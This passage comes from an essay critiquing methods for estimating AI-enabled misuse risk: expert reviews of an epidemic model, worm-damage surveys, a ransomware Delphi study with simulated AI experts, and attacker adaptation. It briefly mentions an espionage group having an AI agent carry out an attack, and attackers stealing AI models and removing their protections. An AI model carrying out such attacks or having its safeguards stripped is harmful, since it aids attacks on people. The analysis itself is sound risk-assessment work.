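These results conflict less than they seem to, because people may often use AI for a step that it makes only slightly easier. In some models, Murray and colleagues also left out the step of avoiding detection, or set its chance of success at 100%, to avoid counting it twice. Those models could not have shown any benefit from AI at that step, which is where Anthropic most often saw attackers use it.

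The data can also be used to check capability tiers. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation (0.28 squared). The number of techniques an account used was an equally weak predictor. The highest-scoring actor, an espionage group that had an AI agent carry out much of its attack, used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. A model that gives everyone in a skill tier the same uplift may therefore miss large differences within the tier. However, the sample contains only people Anthropic caught, and the score mixes AI's help with the user's intent, so the true link between skill and uplift could be stronger.

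### How far reviewers agreed with Righetti

Anthropic's data contain no information about how many biologists might want to cause an epidemic. The main way to check numbers like that is to ask other people.

Righetti had six subject experts and five superforecasters review the lone-actor model in March and April 2025. Righetti picked experts who were easy to reach but had published differing views. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters, and Righetti did not know their opinions beforehand. Each reviewer was advised to spend about five hours on the review.

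The reviewers gave a low and a high estimate for every factor. An online tool multiplied the factors and showed them the result, which they could override with an overall judgement. Afterwards they saw one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own.

Righetti reports that the groups' medians were close to the original estimates, but individual answers differed widely. For some factors, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's. Righetti's summary leaves out much of this disagreement because it uses the median of the low estimates and the median of the high estimates. Suppose three reviewers put a yearly risk at 0.01–0.1%, 0.1–1% and 1–10%. The combined range would be 0.1–1%, although two of the three think the answer almost certainly lies outside it. SaferAI instead pools random draws from every expert's distribution, which for these three reviewers would give a range from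 about 0.01% to about 10%.

The groups also agreed less about AI than about the total risk. The median expert expected 5,000 deaths a year at baseline and 7,000 in the main AI scenario, an increase of 2,000. Righetti expected 2,000 and 14,000, an increase of 12,000. All four totals are in the thousands or low tens of thousands, and the ranges around them are so wide that the two sets look compatible. But the increase is what a company needs to know when it decides on safeguards, and Righetti's is six times as large. At Righetti's value per life, it is the difference between about $18 billion and $105 billion a year. (A difference between two medians is only a rough guide to what a typical expert would give as the increase.)

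### Why agreement is not accuracy

The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and estimates. People who see a number before giving their own tend to stay near it, an effect known as anchoring. Righetti describes the review as a trade-off between giving people more information and anchoring them to it. Reviewers gave quick estimates of the main results before they worked through the evidence. Comparing these with their final answers would be a simple way to measure how far the draft moved them.

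Respondents to the survey by Williams and colleagues had not seen Righetti's figures, so their estimates were less likely to be anchored to them. Their median estimate of the risk of a human-caused epidemic was about 0.3% a year, rising to about 2% in the AI scenario closest to Righetti's. Righetti's corresponding figures are 0.15% and 1.05%. Righetti suggests that the survey's numbers are higher partly because they include laboratory accidents.

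This agreement is encouraging, but it is not independent confirmation. Righetti co-wrote the survey and used its answers to help set the laboratory success rates. The five superforecasters who reviewed the model were chosen for the quality of their answers to the same survey.

Experts who never see one another's answers can still err in the same direction, for example because they have all read the same few case studies. Halstead and Righetti cite research showing that the median of a group is usually more accurate than its individual members, and argue that both random and systematic errors tend to cancel out. This is true of random errors, but systematic errors cancel only if different people err in different directions.

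Suppose each of 11 reviewers makes an error with two independent parts, one shared by everyone and one personal, each with a variance of 1. A single reviewer's error then has a total variance of 2. Averaging the 11 answers cuts the personal part to 1/11 but leaves the shared part at 1, for a total of about 1.09. No number of additional reviewers would bring it below 1. If the reviewers have all overestimated how many plots go unreported, for example, recruiting more of them would make the wrong answer look more certain.

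### Small samples and simulated experts

The worm survey avoided one of these problems by giving respondents a 16-page summary that left out Halstead and Righetti's own estimates. However, some respondents had commented on earlier drafts, so they already knew some of the authors' thinking. Halstead and Righetti now think it would be better to share the full report, because they could not tell why respondents disagreed with them.

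A larger weakness is the small sample. GovAI invited 33 people, but only six experts completed the full first wave and four took part in the second. With four answers, the median is the average of the middle two. If the experts answered 5%, 10%, 60% and 90%, the median would be 35%. If the one who said 10% had said 50% instead, it would be 55%. The expert medians for criminal groups and states could easily have been very different with other volunteers.

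SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its Delphi study, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. It has ten factors, each needing an estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had 50 estimates to make per round. Between rounds, superforecasters led a discussion of the disagreements.

The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of actors, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. A 40% chance of success can rise by a factor of 2.5 at most, but a count of ten groups could rise to 15 or 1,000. The disagreement also grew as the assumed AI became more capable.

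Most of the uncertainty in the result comes from the number of actors. Suppose independent estimates of the number of actors vary by a factor of ten and estimates of the probability of success vary by a factor of two. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, the number of actors accounts for about 92% of the variance in the product of the two, so a more precise probability would barely narrow the final range.

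For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used five simulated experts with different backgrounds, all played by one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the ransomware scenario, they estimated less uplift than the human experts did, and the gap grew as the assumed AI became more capable. They also gave narrower ranges of uncertainty, but this is no reason to trust their estimates more, because they share one model's training and probably its blind spots. The human expert who checked their answers could catch an absurd figure but might miss a consistent tendency to guess low.

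### Direct and decomposed estimates

A modeller can ask people to estimate the total risk, or can break it into factors, ask about each one and multiply the answers. Halstead and Righetti did both. Breaking a question down makes each part easier to think about and shows where people disagree. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that this improves accuracy in some cases, but also that simple models generally match or beat complex ones when data are scarce.

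When people avoid giving high probabilities to single steps, multiplying their estimates gives an overall probability that is far too low. Righetti calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy" in the instructions to reviewers. If an attack has five steps and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the overall chance is 33%. Someone who estimates 60% for each step gets 8%. The mistake is easy to make because the people who pass the early steps are more capable than average. One of Righetti's reviewers found laboratory and operational success too closely linked to estimate the chance of one given the other.

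Asking experts for the total avoids this problem but doesn't show how they reached it. If experts accept every factor but reject the total, they disagree with how the modeller combined the factors. A survey that asked only about the factors would not reveal this disagreement.

In the first wave of the worm survey, respondents estimated overall risk in two ways. They gave the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026, and they assigned probabilities to ranges of total damage from all worms that year. "With AI" means that a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers can write the most powerful exploits.

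| | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion, with AI | 41% (3.5 times baseline) | 15% (3 times baseline) |
| Baseline yearly damage implied by that question | $2.4 billion | $1 billion |
| Baseline yearly damage from all worms, estimated directly | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Yearly damage from all worms, with AI, estimated directly | $67 billion | $33 billion |

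The same people gave both baseline figures for damage, yet the figures differ by a factor of six for experts and ten for superforecasters. The record of two major worms since 2009 suggests about $1 billion a year, and Halstead and Righetti consider the higher figures implausible. The higher figures include smaller and later worms, but this should not make a tenfold difference, because Halstead and Righetti expect a few very large attacks to cause most of the damage.

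Extreme cases probably explain much of the gap. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage. If we take the middle of that range, $5.5 trillion, this adds about $5 billion to expected yearly damage, a third of the experts' total. Superforecasters gave a 0.1% chance, which would account for more than half of theirs. GovAI's risk model cannot produce such an outcome because it limits the damage from a worm to $150 billion.

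People find it hard to distinguish a chance of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, so the direct totals deserve little trust. The comparison still revealed a disagreement, not visible in the factors, about whether a worm could cause trillions of dollars of damage. The methods give much closer estimates of the effect of AI, which multiplies the risk by between 3 and 4.5 in each case. A modeller can put more weight on that ratio than on any of the totals, although the same small group supplied all the estimates.

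### Attackers who adapt

Some critics object to using quantitative risk assessment for attackers at all. Engineers developed the method for systems such as nuclear reactors, whose parts fail at measurable rates. Installing a backup pump does not make a valve fail more often, but attackers can study the defences, wait, and choose another route. The US National Academies raised this problem in their 2008 review of the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment, and so did Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox in a 2011 article on how such methods can mislead terrorism analysts.

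The objection applies to AI safeguards. Suppose 100 attackers each make one attempt. Eighty use a company's AI model, with a 10% chance of success, and 20 use a freely downloadable one, with an 8% chance. The expected number of successes is 9.6. The company then blocks all misuse of its model. If the modeller holds everything else fixed, only the 20 remain, the expected number falls to 1.6, and the safeguards appear to remove 83% of the risk. If the other 80 switch to the downloadable model, the expected number is 8, and the safeguards remove 17%.

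Attackers may also know things that the modeller does not. If one company in 20 has a serious weakness and the modeller doesn't know which, they could reasonably give an attack on any of them a 5% chance of success. A hacker who has found the weak company will attack only that one and will almost certainly succeed. The 5% may be a fair estimate for a company picked at random, but it is a poor forecast of how often real attacks succeed.

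Halstead and Righetti defend explicit numbers by arguing that the main alternative, intuition, has biases too. They accept that a precise figure can create false confidence, but say that numbers at least let people see why they disagree. Earlier work on nuclear terrorism supports this. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models but reached very different conclusions. Readers can compare their assumptions one by one, which would not be possible if the two had only called the threat "serious" or "exaggerated".

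This reply is a good answer to anyone who prefers verbal judgements, which can ignore adaptation just as easily, but it does not make a model with fixed probabilities correct. To correct the model, the modeller has to re-estimate what attackers would do after each change in defences, including how many would switch methods or give up. Righetti's AI scenario takes a small step in this direction by doubling the radicalisation rate of people without doctorates. Direct estimates can take adaptation into account without extra factors. For example, when asked about safeguards, many respondents to the worm survey worried that sophisticated groups would steal an AI model, remove its protections and sell exploits to others.

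### Forecasts that have come due

The best way to test a forecast is to compare it with what happens. According to Righetti, experts surveyed in 2005 for the US senator Richard Lugar gave a 50% chance of an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five years, equivalent to about 13% a year.

The five-year forecast period ended in 2010, but whether 50% was too high or too low depends on what counts as an attack. Binder's database lists 284 attacks and attempts by non-state actors from 1990 to 2024, or about eight a year. If all of these count, at least one attack within five years was nearly certain, and 50% was far too low. If only an epidemic or a nuclear explosion counts, there was no attack, and 50% looks too high. A forecast can be scored fairly only if the question specifies in advance which events count.

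A single forecast of 50% also gives almost no evidence of whether the experts were good judges of the threat. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting skill, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, while a 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Testing the experts' judgment would take many forecasts on similar questions.

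Estimates for rarer events are even harder to check. If the true risk of a lone-actor epidemic is 0.15% a year, as Righetti estimates, the chance of 30 years without one is 96%. If the risk is 1.4%, the top of Righetti's range, the chance is 66%. Thirty years without such an epidemic would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower estimate over the higher one, even though they differ ninefold. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, made the same general point about checking predictions of rare events against the past.

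The worm survey's forecasts for 2026 have a different weakness. They are conditional, so the damage worms do that year can't show whether either forecast was right. The baseline assumes that AI stopped improving in 2025, which did not happen. The AI forecast assumes a particular test result that no published study has reported. Only the predicted dates for reaching that level of AI ability can be checked directly, and they already look too late.

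Some factors are easier to test than the total. Righetti specifies the trial behind the AI scenario: 100 STEM graduates, three months, $100,000 to spend, and a comparison group that has the Internet and AI models no better than those of 2023. With 50 people in each group and Righetti's success rates of 1% and 11%, the trial would be expected to produce about one success or none without the newer AI and five or six with it. If the AI group had no successes, the 11% estimate would be very hard to defend, because the chance of that result at a true rate of 11% is about 0.3%. No comparable experiment can measure how many of those graduates would ever want to attack.
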